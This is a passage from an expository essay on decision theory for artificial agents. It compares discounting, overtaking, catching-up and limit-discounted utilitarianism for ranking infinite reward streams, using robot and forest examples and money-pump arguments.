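With geometric weights, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by δ, so the agent prefers the 15 whenever δ is above 2/3, however far off the choice is. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that when the discount depends only on distance from the present, a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will generally stick to it only if the weights are geometric.

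Other schedules become possible if the discount can depend on the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Time Consistent Discounting* that the agent never changes its plans, in any environment, exactly when the weights it gives to rewards at each age are the original weights for the remaining steps multiplied by some constant. This is because a choice between two rewards depends only on the ratio of their weights. In the hyperbolic example, the later reward is 1.5 times as large as the earlier one. The earlier reward's weight is at first 12/11 times the later one's, so the agent prefers the later reward. The ratio then rises to 2, and the agent switches to the earlier reward.

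An agent can therefore tie any schedule of weights to calendar dates and follow it consistently. It can count every step up to a fixed date in full and ignore the rest, or give step t a weight of 1/t². With the second schedule, its effective horizon roughly equals its age, so at age 100 it looks about 100 steps ahead. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a consistent schedule with a growing horizon. The agent then has to keep track of its age, because the best action can depend on age as well as on the rest of its present situation. Another drawback is that two identical machines that start their clocks at different times can disagree about the same two rewards on the same two dates.

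Such schedules violate stationarity. *Generalized time-invariant overtaking* (Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee, 2010) states the usual defence of that axiom, which is that consistency requires stationarity if preferences stay the same over time. This defence does not apply to an agent whose weights follow the calendar, because its preferences change with its age.

Inconsistency can harm an agent even when nobody exploits it. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward that is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. If it counts only the present step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. A geometric agent with δ = 0.99 collects either 9/10 at step 9 or 10/11 at step 10, which it values equally. Many game-playing programs also search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter say that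 serious trouble seems rare, presumably because few games have this reward structure. They also prove that small departures from consistent weights cause only small losses, so rounding errors are harmless, and so is cutting off a geometric schedule at a large enough depth.

Strotz saw two remedies for someone who knows they will change their mind. They can bind themselves in advance, or choose the best plan they will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter model the second as a game between the agent's successive selves. They show that a stable plan exists under fairly general assumptions, but there may be several. The agent that looks two steps ahead can settle on collecting the reward at odd steps or at even steps, and it gets 1/2 in one case and 2/3 in the other.

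Chichilnisky's own answer to the dictatorship of the present runs into the same difficulty. It adds to the discounted value a term for the stream's long-run behaviour, such as its lower limit. Suppose that the two parts have equal weight, that δ is 0.99, and that after 79 lean generations the next ones can either cut the forest down or preserve it and live on a utility of 0.25 forever. Preserving the forest scores 0.42 at the outset, against 0.30 for cutting it, but after the 79 generations it scores 0.50, against 0.55 for cutting. So if each generation applies the rule afresh, they will still cut the forest down.

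### Reasons to give a machine a discount factor

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as part of an agent's preferences, while computer scientists often treat it as a setting to tune. An argument for one use may not support the other.

The most common argument for discounting is mathematical convenience. An agent that acts forever needs finite totals and a learning algorithm that converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that discounting provides both when rewards are bounded. The standard method starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best achievable sum of the next reward and δ times the guessed value of the next state. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d, they differ by at most δd after one update. With δ = 0.99, a thousand updates shrink any initial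 error to at most about 0.00004 of its size.

But discounting may make the agent solve the wrong problem. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should move along a line from position 0 to position 5, where each action taken at position x costs x + 1. The walk costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. With δ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for walking and 10 for pushing, so the robot pushes forever and its undiscounted cost is infinite.

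Any discount factor above about 0.92 gets this robot to its goal, but the threshold depends on the task, and the designer may not know it beforehand. Tasks that are sure to end don't need discounting at all. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a factor of 1 still gives finite totals for such tasks, while a lower factor favours early success even if only success matters. At δ = 0.99, a 50% chance of success after 10 steps scores 0.45, while a 90% chance after 100 steps scores 0.33.

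A better argument for discounting during training is that an agent's predictions about the distant future are unreliable. If each reward forecast may be off by up to e, the estimate of the discounted total may be off by up to e/(1 − δ). Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the maximum error from 100e to 10e. *AdaGamma* (2026) cites several studies that treat a low discount factor as regularization, a deliberate simplification that keeps a learner from relying too much on noisy estimates. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that neural-network agents generally learn more stably with a factor below 1, even when the real objective is undiscounted.

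One objection to discounting for uncertainty is that not knowing what will happen in 1,000 steps is no reason to care less about it. Even if an engineer knows that a tank will start to leak at step 1,000, a fixed discount factor shrinks the damage as much as if the leak were a wild guess. Designers can answer that they train the agent with whatever factor works best, then judge the resulting policy by its undiscounted results. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but designers who give this answer concede that the discount factor is not part of the goal.

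A designer might instead make the machine favour earlier benefits simply because they are earlier, since the people it serves would rather have things sooner. This assumes that the machine should act on those people's preferences and that they discount the future at a constant rate. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who prefer $100 sooner to $110 later may reverse that preference when both payments are delayed equally. A machine that copied such preferences would make the same reversals.

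Pitis argues that coherent preferences do not always fit a fixed discount factor. In his example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down a level but never climb back. The low, middle and high paths have utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and some routes that combine paths are also assigned utilities. No three-state model with a fixed factor below 1 reproduces all of these numbers. Pitis uses seven axioms of rational planning to derive a more general rule, in which the discount factor depends on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

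In defence of the fixed factor, Pitis also proves that for any δ below 1 a designer can choose rewards under which the best policy ranks first and has its correct value. The other policies may still be ranked wrongly, which matters because a real machine may never find the best policy and have to choose among the rest.

Ramsey's moral objection also applies when the later rewards belong to other people. Sidgwick also held that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Arrow replied that equal treatment would require too much sacrifice from the present generation. If a sacrifice today brings a small benefit to every later generation, the undiscounted gain is infinite and justifies any finite sacrifice. With δ = 0.99, a permanent gain of 0.01 per step, starting at the next step, justifies giving up at most 0.99 now. Koopmans thought the resulting loss to distant generations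 was perhaps regrettable, but not morally wrong.

Lauwers replies that Arrow's argument assumes later generations are never worse off than earlier ones. If growth gives way to decline, discounting may become a serious wrong rather than a minor one. Discounting protects the present generation by giving less weight to every distant claim, including the claims of people whom the present generation harms. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, a loss of 23,000 that occurs 1,000 steps from now counts for less than a loss of 1 today. Arrow's point is a good reason to limit how much a machine may demand of the present generation, but a fixed discount is a crude way to set that limit.

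The remaining argument for discounting is based on the risk that the agent will stop existing. As we saw earlier, if this risk is known and constant at 1 − δ per step, and nothing of value happens afterward, then the total discounted by a fixed factor δ equals the expected undiscounted total. This is the most defensible argument for the formula because it doesn't require treating any moment as less important than another.

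A fixed discount factor δ represents risk poorly because risks vary and the agent can change them. A robot that earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of failing after each step can expect to earn 100. If maintenance halves the risk, it can expect 200. But if the designer has fixed δ at 0.99, the robot's calculated total is 100 with or without maintenance. It is better to include "ended" as a state with no reward and let the chance of reaching it depend on what the agent does. Lattimore and Hutter report a similar proposal, to leave risk to the model of the environment and drop the explicit discount. The designer must also identify what ends. When a machine that manages a forest breaks down, the forest and the people who use it remain, so the machine's own failure rate is the wrong one to use.

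### When the risk of ending is unknown

A hazard rate and a pure time preference can produce the same weights, but evidence about survival changes only the hazard rate. This is because the hazard rate is a belief that can be mistaken, while the time preference is part of what the agent wants. Suppose the agent learns for certain that it will survive for another 1,000 steps. If it discounted only because of the hazard, it now gives a reward at that point its full weight. If it has a pure time preference of 1% per step, the weight is still 0.00004.

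The difference matters when the agent doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose the chance of ending is either 1% or 0.1% per step, and the two are equally likely. The chance of surviving t steps is then the average of 0.99ᵗ and 0.999ᵗ. The effective rate starts at 0.55% per step. It falls to about 0.36% after 100 steps and about 0.11% after 500, because an agent that has lasted that long is probably in the low-risk case.

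A reward 1,000 steps away therefore has a weight of 0.18. Averaging the rates instead of the survival chances would give a constant rate of 0.55% and a weight of 0.004. As Ord explains, the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest plausible hazard rate, for reasons like those the economist Martin Weitzman gave in 1998.

A declining discount rate need not cause preference reversals. In the earlier case, where belief about the hazard rate falls off exponentially with a mean of 1, the survival curve is 1/(1 + t), the same as the hyperbolic schedule. The agent plans to take 15 at step 11 rather than 10 at step 10. When it reaches step 10, it has learned from its survival that the hazard is probably low, and its chance of lasting one more step is 11/12. The 15 is then worth 13.75, more than 10, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent's discounting satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition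 because updating on survival multiplies all the remaining weights by the same constant. The agent would reverse its preference only if it forgot what it had learned and started again with weights of 1 and 1/2.

But these weights have an infinite sum, so a designer who discounts only for the risk of ending, and who can't rule out arbitrarily low risks, may still need a way to compare infinite totals.

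## Overtaking and catching-up

An agent can compare two streams with infinite totals by tracking how far one is ahead of the other. Let D(T) be the partial sum of stream u at step T minus that of stream v. If u is (1,1,1,...) and v is (0,1,1,...), both totals are infinite, but D(T) is 1 at every step. Overtaking and catching-up rank streams by how D(T) behaves in the long run.

### Two rules and their names

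Von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*, and Atsumi, in the same year, introduced rules of this kind to study how an economy that never ends should build up its wealth. Jonsson and Voorneveld follow the economist David Gale, who wrote in 1967, in distinguishing two of them:

- Overtaking: u is at least as good as v if, from some step on, D(T) is never below 0.
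- Catching-up: u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of D(T) is at least 0. In other words, however small a margin we pick, D(T) eventually stays above minus that margin.

Under either rule, u is better than v if u is at least as good as v but not the other way round. The streams tie if each is at least as good as the other, and they are unranked if neither is.

Overtaking and catching-up can rank two streams differently when the gap between their cumulative totals shrinks toward 0 without reaching it. Let u be (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and let v be the same stream delayed by one step, (0, 1/2, 1/4, ...). Then D(T) takes the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... It is always positive, so u is better under overtaking. But it eventually falls below every positive margin, so the streams tie under catching-up.

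I find the tie more sensible, since both streams have an ordinary sum of 1. The strict preference is also oddly fragile. If we raise the first value of v from 0 to 0.001, D(T) becomes negative at step 10 and stays negative, so v becomes the better stream. No increase in that value would exactly compensate an agent that uses overtaking for the delay, because the agent prefers the other stream when there is no increase and prefers v after any positive increase.

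Authors use the names differently, which can change a verdict. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) compares strategies by their chance of having reached a target by each period. One strategy "overtakes" another only if its chance is strictly greater from some period on. It "weakly overtakes" the other if its chance is at least as great from some period on and strictly greater infinitely often. Jonsson, writing alone, uses "overtaking" for the lower-limit rule. Asheim and colleagues, in an early version of their paper, call the "at least" rule "catching up". The table applies each definition to the robot streams and the delayed stream.

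| u against v | D(T) | Overtaking, "at least" | Overtaking, "strictly greater" | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2,...) against (1,1,1,...) | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | u better | u better | u better |
| (1,1,1,...) against (0,1,1,...) | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | u better | u better | u better |
| (0,1,1,...) against (1,0,1,0,...) | −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, ... | u better | u better | u better |
| (1,0,1,0,...) against (0,1,0,1,...) | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | u better | unranked | u better |
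| (1/2,1/4,...) against (0,1/2,1/4,...) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | u better | u better | tie |

From here on, "overtaking" means the "at least" version. Overtaking and catching-up both rank the five robot streams in the same order as discounting at δ = 0.99, but they rank the forest plans differently. With 79 lean generations and 79 generations of heavy cutting, the destructive plan yields 86.9 in total and then nothing. The moderate plan yields 0.25 per generation, so its running total is higher from generation 348 onward, and both rules rank it above the destructive plan.

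### What the rules satisfy

Both rules satisfy Strong Pareto, because a gain at one step with no loss elsewhere keeps D(T) above 0 from that step on. They satisfy finite anonymity, because swapping two values changes the partial sums only before the later of the two steps. They satisfy stationarity because a shared first value cancels out of D(T), and additivity because any stream added to both sides cancels too. Neither rule is complete, and no explicit rule with these properties can be. Jonsson and Voorneveld add the requirement that when the differences between two streams have a finite sum, the sign of that sum should determine the ranking. Catching-up meets this requirement but overtaking doesn't, as the delayed stream shows.

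Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, derived overtaking from the idea that "decisions on infinite programs are consistent with decisions on finite programs" if the finite programs are long enough. This is probably the best argument for using the rule in a machine. Every robot eventually stops, and the designer seldom knows when. If one policy overtakes another, its total is at least as large for every stopping time beyond some step, and the designer can know this without a discount factor or a probability of failure. However, the rule sets no limit on how late that step may be. If people stop using the forest after 300 generations, the moderate plan will have yielded a total of only 75, and they would have done better to cut the forest down.

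Both rules can also rank one stream above another because of very few stopping times. In an example from Jonsson and Voorneveld, a stream has a 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and a 0 at every other step. If we delay it by one step, the original's running total is larger by 1 at exactly those steps and equal at all others. Both rules rank the original strictly higher, although its total is larger at only 19 of the first million stopping times.

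### Does the order of counting matter?

Partial sums depend on the order in which we add things up. Asheim and colleagues show how much with these two streams:

x = (3/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

The lead of x is 3/2, 1/2, 3/2, 1/2 and so on, so x is better under every definition in the table. Now rearrange both streams in the same way. Move step 2 to the front, every other even step two places earlier, and every odd step two places later:

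x′ = (0, 0, 3/2, 0, 1, 0, ...)

y′ = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

This time y′ leads by 1, 2, 1/2, 3/2, 1/2, 3/2 and so on, so it is better under every definition. The choice at each step is still between the same two values. The only change is that the total at every even stopping time now includes one more even step and one fewer odd step than before. A single pair of steps can change the ranking because x's total gain over y at the odd steps is infinite, and so is its total loss at the even ones.

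This objection is serious for people or places, which have no natural order. If an agent distributes goods among infinitely many planets, its decision shouldn't depend on how the planets are numbered. But a robot's rewards arrive in a fixed order, and the partial sum at step T is what it would have earned had it stopped there. The rearranged sums don't correspond to any time at which it could have stopped. For a single agent's rewards, then, the order of time seems to me a sufficient answer to the objection.

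This answer is weaker if the numbers stand for people who live at different times, since only the generations come in sequence. A designer can avoid that difficulty by first adding up the utilities within each generation, provided every generation is finite. But Asheim and colleagues suggest that if all generations count equally, the order in which we count them shouldn't matter. Their own rule ignores order. It ranks u above v if u has the larger total on some finite set of steps and on every finite set containing it. This happens when some finite collection of u's gains outweighs any finite collection of its losses. For example, (1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) gains 1 at the first step against (0, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, ...) and then loses 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The losses never add up to more than 1/2, so the first stream is better in any order. Of the robot pairs in the table, only the battery pair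 becomes unranked under this rule, which is a minor drawback.

The natural order of time doesn't determine how long a step should be. If the designer records the battery robots' earnings in shifts of two steps, both robots earn 1 in every shift, and the pair ties. A rule by Fleurbaey and Michel groups steps in this way, comparing totals only at every k-th step, for some k. According to Asheim and colleagues, this makes the rule violate stationarity, for the reason we saw when the two battery streams tied. The safest choice is the shortest step at which rewards arrive, since longer steps leave out times at which the agent might stop.

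### A process with no optimal policy

A robot earns 2 for each step it spends serving customers, and must recharge for one step after each. It starts with a full battery and can either serve at once or first do a small job that earns c and leaves the battery full. The process has three states, which are the starting state, "empty" and "charged". After the first step, the robot alternates between "empty" and "charged" and has no further choices. Jonsson uses a process of this form, adapted from Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*.

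Serving at once gives u = (2,0,2,0,...), and doing the job first gives v = (c,2,0,2,0,...). The differences u − v are 2 − c, −2, 2, −2 and so on, so their running sum D(T) alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is 0 or less, D(T) is never negative and serving at once is better. If c is 2 or more, D(T) is never positive and doing the job first is better. If c is between 0 and 2, D(T) changes sign at every step, so neither overtaking nor catching-up ranks the pair.

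The stream v is u delayed by one step, with c as compensation. An agent that uses these rules can tell that c = 0 is too little compensation and that c = 2 is enough, but it can't rank the streams for any c in between, even 0.01 or 1.99. Grouping the steps into pairs would give a ranking, but the ranking would depend on where the pairs started. Pairing from step 1 makes v better for every c above 0, whereas counting step 1 alone and pairing from step 2 makes u better for every c below 2. Tossing a coin to choose between the streams doesn't help either, because the expected rewards are then (1 + c/2, 1, 1, 1, ...), which the rules can't rank against u or v.

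Jonsson calls a policy optimal only if it is at least as good as every other, and by that standard the robot has no optimal policy when c is between 0 and 2. But he notes that studies of economic growth often call a policy optimal if no other policy beats it, and by that standard both of the robot's policies are optimal. *Reachability and safety objectives* also uses the word in this weaker sense, calling a strategy "strongly overtaking optimal" if no strategy weakly overtakes it. "Unbeaten" is a clearer word for this, since a policy that no other beats may not be comparable with any of them.

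*On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* proves that policies that are optimal in the stronger sense do exist under general convexity assumptions, and that the optimal paths settle towards a steady state. Convexity means, roughly, that the agent can blend any two plans into an intermediate one, as an economy does when it divides its income between saving and spending. The robot can't settle towards a steady state because its battery keeps it alternating between 2 and 0.

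A little unreliability can allow catching-up to rank the two options. Suppose recharging fails one time in ten, and the agent compares expected rewards. The expected reward still swings up and down, but the swings shrink by a tenth at each step, so it converges to about 0.947. D(T) equals the expected reward at step T minus c, so catching-up now ranks serving at once higher if c is below this limit and lower if c is above it. If c equals the limit exactly, the two options tie under catching-up, but overtaking still leaves them unranked because D(T) keeps changing sign as it shrinks.

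Jonsson shows that when states and actions are finite in number, the expected rewards of a stationary policy consist of a repeating cycle plus a remainder with a finite sum. If two policies have different long-run averages, catching-up ranks the one with the higher average above the other. It can therefore leave them unranked only if their averages are equal and their cycles differ at some time steps. Randomness doesn't always remove the cycles, and Jonsson cites random processes that also lack an overtaking-optimal policy.

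### Exploiting an agent with gaps

An agent facing unranked options could pick any option that no other option beats. This seems harmless in a single choice, but over a series of choices the agent can give something up and get nothing in return, as Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows in detail.

Let A be the robot's stream (2,0,2,0,...) and let B be (1,2,0,2,0,...), the alternative with c = 1. A and B are unranked. Let A − 0.1 be A with 0.1 subtracted from its first value. A is better than A − 0.1, but A − 0.1 and B are also unranked, because D(T) alternates between 0.9 and −1.1. Before the first step, a trader makes two offers to an agent that holds a claim to A.

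1. The agent may exchange A for B. B is not worse than A, so the agent may accept.
2. The agent may then exchange B for A − 0.1. This is not worse than B, so the agent may accept again.

The agent now holds A − 0.1, although it could have kept A. If it had regarded A and B as equally good, it would have refused the second offer, because A − 0.1 would then be worse than B. The trader can charge another 0.1 for every further swap, because the two streams stay unranked as long as the fees taken from each differ by less than 1. An agent that settles such choices by tossing a coin accepts about half the offers, so it loses about 50 over a thousand offers.

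Gustafsson grants that nothing forces the agent to lose. It may stop at B, in which case the trader has only swapped one stream for another. But he argues that accepting the first offer is still irrational. The second exchange can't be the mistake, because by then A is gone and A − 0.1 is no worse than B, so the first exchange must be. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent actually does later, the first exchange is a mistake even if the agent stops at B. A cautious agent therefore avoids any option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better, so it refuses the first offer and keeps A.

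Gustafsson then argues that this caution can harm the agent. Suppose it holds A and will receive up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series, and declining all four leaves it with A. The agent works out what it would do by reasoning backward from the last offer.

| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | B − 0.1 | It may accept, since A and B − 0.1 are unranked. |
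| 3 | B | It accepts. Declining might lead to B − 0.1, which is worse than B, and to nothing better. |
| 2 | A − 0.2 | It may accept. Declining leads to B, which is unranked against A − 0.2. |
| 1 | A − 0.1 | It accepts. Declining might lead to A − 0.2, which is worse, and to nothing better. |

So the agent gives up 0.1 immediately to protect itself from its own later choices. This time its preferences and caution together require it to do so.

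### Committing to a plan

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that agents like this one must pursue dominated strategies. Thornley points out that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. The doubtful assumption here is that an agent should consider only the options that are still open. Thornley proposes a policy that violates this assumption, under which an agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

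An agent that has given up A for B then refuses A − 0.1, which doesn't go against its preferences because B is no worse. Faced with the four offers, it would refuse A − 0.2 after declining A − 0.1, and B − 0.1 after declining B. Declining the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to accept a loss.

Gustafsson would object that the loss of A is a sunk cost by the time of the second exchange, and that the agent should consider only the remaining options. This may be good advice for a person without a settled plan. But a designer can judge a policy by its results, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy pays none of these fees. The agent does need to remember the options it has declined, so its action no longer depends only on the options still available.

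Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a related rule for choosing among whole plans, meant to ensure that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the series of four offers, the only unbeaten plans are to decline everything and keep A, or to wait for the third offer and take B. Every other plan ends in a stream that is worse than A or worse than B. An agent that picks an unbeaten plan and follows it therefore avoids a sure loss.

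Under overtaking and catching-up, an unbeaten plan stays unbeaten at every later step, at least when the agent knows the consequences of its actions. Suppose that, halfway through such a plan, the agent found a better way to continue. The rewards it had already received would be the same either way, so by stationarity the plan with the new continuation would have been better from the start, which is impossible if the original plan was unbeaten. The agent therefore never has to continue with a plan it has come to regard as worse than another.

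One critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent that commits itself at the start will behave as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in its preferences make no practical difference. Petersen replies that the gaps determine which plans are permissible in the first place, and that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since an agent that takes B today may take A when it next faces the same options. The dispute matters most for a proposal by Thornley that uses gaps to make a machine neutral about when people shut it down. Overtaking doesn't supply such gaps, because if every step of operation adds utility, a stream that stops at step 100 is strictly worse than one that is the same up to then and continues.

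Commitment is enough for a designer who only wants to avoid exploitation, but it doesn't improve the choice of plan. When c is 1.99, the robot may commit to serving at once, which puts it 0.01 ahead at odd stopping times and 1.99 behind at even ones. This looks like a poor choice, even though nobody can exploit it.

### Completing the ranking

The alternative is to fill the gaps, but we can't do so by declaring unranked streams equally good. The stream (2,0,2,0,...) is unranked against its delayed copy whether the compensation is 0.5 or 1.5. If it tied with both copies, they would have to tie with each other, but the copy with 1.5 is plainly better. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the same argument for someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

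Nor can the agent safely consult a second rule whenever overtaking is silent. Suppose it breaks deadlocks by discounting at δ = 0.99, and consider three streams:

- X is (2,0,2,0,...).
- Y is X delayed by one step with compensation of 1.2.
- Z is X delayed by one step with compensation of 0.5, plus an extra 1 at step 1,001.

Z trails Y by 0.7 for 1,000 steps and then leads by 0.3 forever, so Z is better than Y under overtaking. Overtaking does not rank X against either, so the agent uses discounting for those comparisons. Under discounting, the delay is worth about 1.005, which puts Y above X and X above Z. The agent therefore prefers Z to Y, Y to X and X to Z, and a trader can charge it a fee each time it goes around this cycle. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that the money pump against violations of transitivity is more serious than the one against incompleteness, so filling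 the gaps in overtaking with discounting leaves the agent worse off than the gaps did.

A sound completion must preserve the existing verdicts and be transitive. No explicit rule can do this for all streams, but a robot with finitely many states doesn't need to rank them all. Jonsson points out that complete, explicit rankings exist for the streams that stationary policies generate in finite-state processes. Denardo and Miller proved that optimal stationary policies exist if the agent averages the partial sums over ever longer horizons instead of requiring one stream to stay ahead. For the robot, D(T) averages 1 − c, so the job is worth doing when c is above 1. Letting the discount factor approach 1 gives the same threshold.

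## Letting the discount rate go to zero

If the robot's small job pays between 0 and 2, neither overtaking nor catching-up tells it whether to do the job first or serve at once. A fixed discount factor settles the question but favours early steps. Jonsson and Voorneveld avoid both problems by discounting the difference between two streams and then letting the discount factor δ approach 1. Under their rule, limit-discounted utilitarianism, u is at least as good as v if

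lim inf (as δ → 1) of [(u₁ − v₁) + δ(u₂ − v₂) + δ²(u₃ − v₃) + ...] ≥ 0

In other words, however small a margin we pick, the discounted difference stays above minus that margin once δ is close enough to 1.

For the two battery streams, (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...), the discounted difference is

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... = 1/(1 + δ)

This is 0.526 at δ = 0.9 and 0.503 at δ = 0.99. It approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1, so starting charged is better by half a unit.

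The rule uses discount factors but treats all steps equally in the limit. Swapping the first two values of (1,0,0,...) lowers its discounted value by 1 − δ, which goes to zero as δ approaches 1. The rule also ranks the moderate forest plan above the plan that clears the forest after 158 generations, because the moderate plan's discounted value, 0.25/(1 − δ), grows without bound as δ approaches 1, while the other plan's total is finite.

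### Abel and Cesàro sums

The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... has no ordinary sum, because its partial sums alternate between 1 and 0. Cesàro summation averages the first T partial sums and lets T grow. Here the averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, ..., which approach 1/2. Abel summation multiplies the terms by 1, δ, δ² and so on, adds them up, and lets δ approach 1, which also gives 1/2. Frobenius proved in 1880 that whenever a series has a Cesàro sum, it has the same Abel sum. The converse is false, since the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... has an Abel sum of 1/4, but the averages of its partial sums alternate between 0 and values that approach 1/2.

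Both methods average over possible stopping times. If D(T) is the lead of u over v after T steps, we can rewrite the discounted difference as

(1 − δ) × [D(1) + δD(2) + δ²D(3) + ...]

Suppose a robot has a probability 1 − δ of failing after each step. The weight on D(T) is the probability that it stops after exactly T steps. Limit-discounted utilitarianism therefore takes the expected lead of one stream over the other when the robot stops, and lets the risk of failure shrink to zero. Cesàro summation instead treats every stopping time up to some horizon as equally likely.

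This averaging removes a weakness of overtaking and catching-up. Both rank the stream with a 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ... above its delayed copy, even though the first stream's running total is almost never ahead. Limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks the two equally because the average lead is 0.

The rule still depends on the order of the steps. In the example from Asheim and colleagues, rearranging two streams in the same way reverses their ranking under this rule, as it does under overtaking. The average lead is 1 for x in the original order and 1 for y in the new one.

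### What a delay is worth

Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's compensation principle, an agent that must wait one step for a stream to begin is exactly compensated if it receives the stream's long-run average in the meantime, provided that average exists. The stream (1,0,1,0,...) has a long-run average of 1/2, so it is exactly as good as (1/2,1,0,1,0,...). By Strong Pareto, (1/2,1,0,1,0,...) is better than (0,1,0,1,0,...), so (1,0,1,0,...) is also better than (0,1,0,1,0,...).

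We can derive the utility c that makes up for delaying a repeating stream such as u = (2,0,2,0,...) by one step. Suppose such a c exists, so that (c,u) ties with u. By stationarity, (c,c,u) ties with (c,u), so by transitivity (c,c,u) ties with u. These two streams differ only in the first two steps, where (c,c,u) has c, c and u has 2, 0. Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and additivity together imply that streams that differ at finitely many steps rank by their totals over those steps. So 2c = 2, and c = 1.

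This argument does not show that any amount of compensation exactly makes up for the delay. Overtaking meets all of the argument's conditions, yet under overtaking no amount produces a tie. The compensation principle adds the assumption that some amount does. The principle also covers streams with irregular cycles, to which the argument does not extend. For example, (0,1,0,0,1,1,0,0,0,1,1,1,...) has an average of 1/2 but contains ever longer runs of zeros.

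Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that their rule satisfies Strong Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle, and that any transitive ranking with these three properties agrees with theirs on every pair of streams whose differences have a finite sum or eventually repeat. The main step is to treat the running leads D(1), D(2), D(3), ... as a stream D. The difference u − v equals D minus (0,D), which is D delayed by one step, so by additivity comparing u with v is the same as comparing D with (0,D). If the average lead is m, then D ties with (m,D) under the compensation principle, and (m,D) beats (0,D) under Strong Pareto exactly when m is positive. So u is better exactly when its average lead is positive. A separate argument covers pairs in which the lead grows without bound.

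For the robot, the average lead of serving at once over doing the job first is 1 − c.

### Comparison with the earlier rules

Jonsson and Voorneveld compare their rule with overtaking, catching-up and a more cautious rule by Basu and Mitra. Under the Basu–Mitra rule, stream u is at least as good as stream v only if there is some step up to which u's total is at least as high as v's and after which u is never lower than v.

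All four rules satisfy Strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity and additivity, but only limit-discounted utilitarianism satisfies the compensation principle. Of the four, only limit-discounted utilitarianism and catching-up rank two streams by the sum of their differences whenever that sum is finite. Only the Basu–Mitra rule violates a relaxed form of Brock's condition. To apply this condition, we cut off two streams u and v at the same step and replace everything after it with zeros. If the cut-off u is better than the cut-off v for every late enough step, then the uncut u must be at least as good as the uncut v.

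Limit-discounted utilitarianism ranks u at least as high as v whenever any of the other three rules does. It never reverses a strict preference under overtaking or catching-up, but it can turn one into a tie, as with the stream that has a 1 at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on.

An agent that lets the discount rate go to zero also avoids the exploitation that gaps in overtaking allowed. With c = 1, the robot's streams A and B tie, so the trader can no longer profit from swapping them. The streams X, Y and Z, which formed a cycle when the agent used ordinary discounting to fill the gaps in overtaking, now have a consistent order. Delaying X loses 1 unit of utility, and the extra payments total 1.2 in Y and 1.5 in Z, so Z beats Y and Y beats X.

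### A pair the rule cannot rank

The rule is still incomplete, and Jonsson and Voorneveld give a pair of streams that it leaves unranked. Let u be 1 at steps 4, 12, 48, 240, ... (twice each factorial from 2! on), −1 at steps 6, 24, 120, 720, ... (each factorial from 3! on), and 0 at every other step. The running total of u is 1 from step 12 to step 23, 0 from step 24 to step 47, and 1 from step 48 to step 119. It keeps alternating between 0 and 1 in ever longer blocks. Let v be (r,0,0,...).

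The average of u's running total over the first T steps swings forever between values near 1/2 and values near 1. It falls to about 1/2 because each block of zeros is about as long as everything before it. The discounted average falls only to 3/4, because the weights in a block from step N to step 2N − 1 add up to about b − b², where b is δᴺ. The value of b − b² is never more than 1/4. The discounted average swings between 3/4 and 1 as δ approaches 1. If r is between 3/4 and 1, each stream leads for some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, so the rule cannot rank them.

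If r is between 1/2 and 3/4, u is better under limit-discounted utilitarianism, but comparing plain averages of the running totals still gives no ranking. Abel sums therefore rank some pairs that Cesàro sums do not.

### Gain and bias

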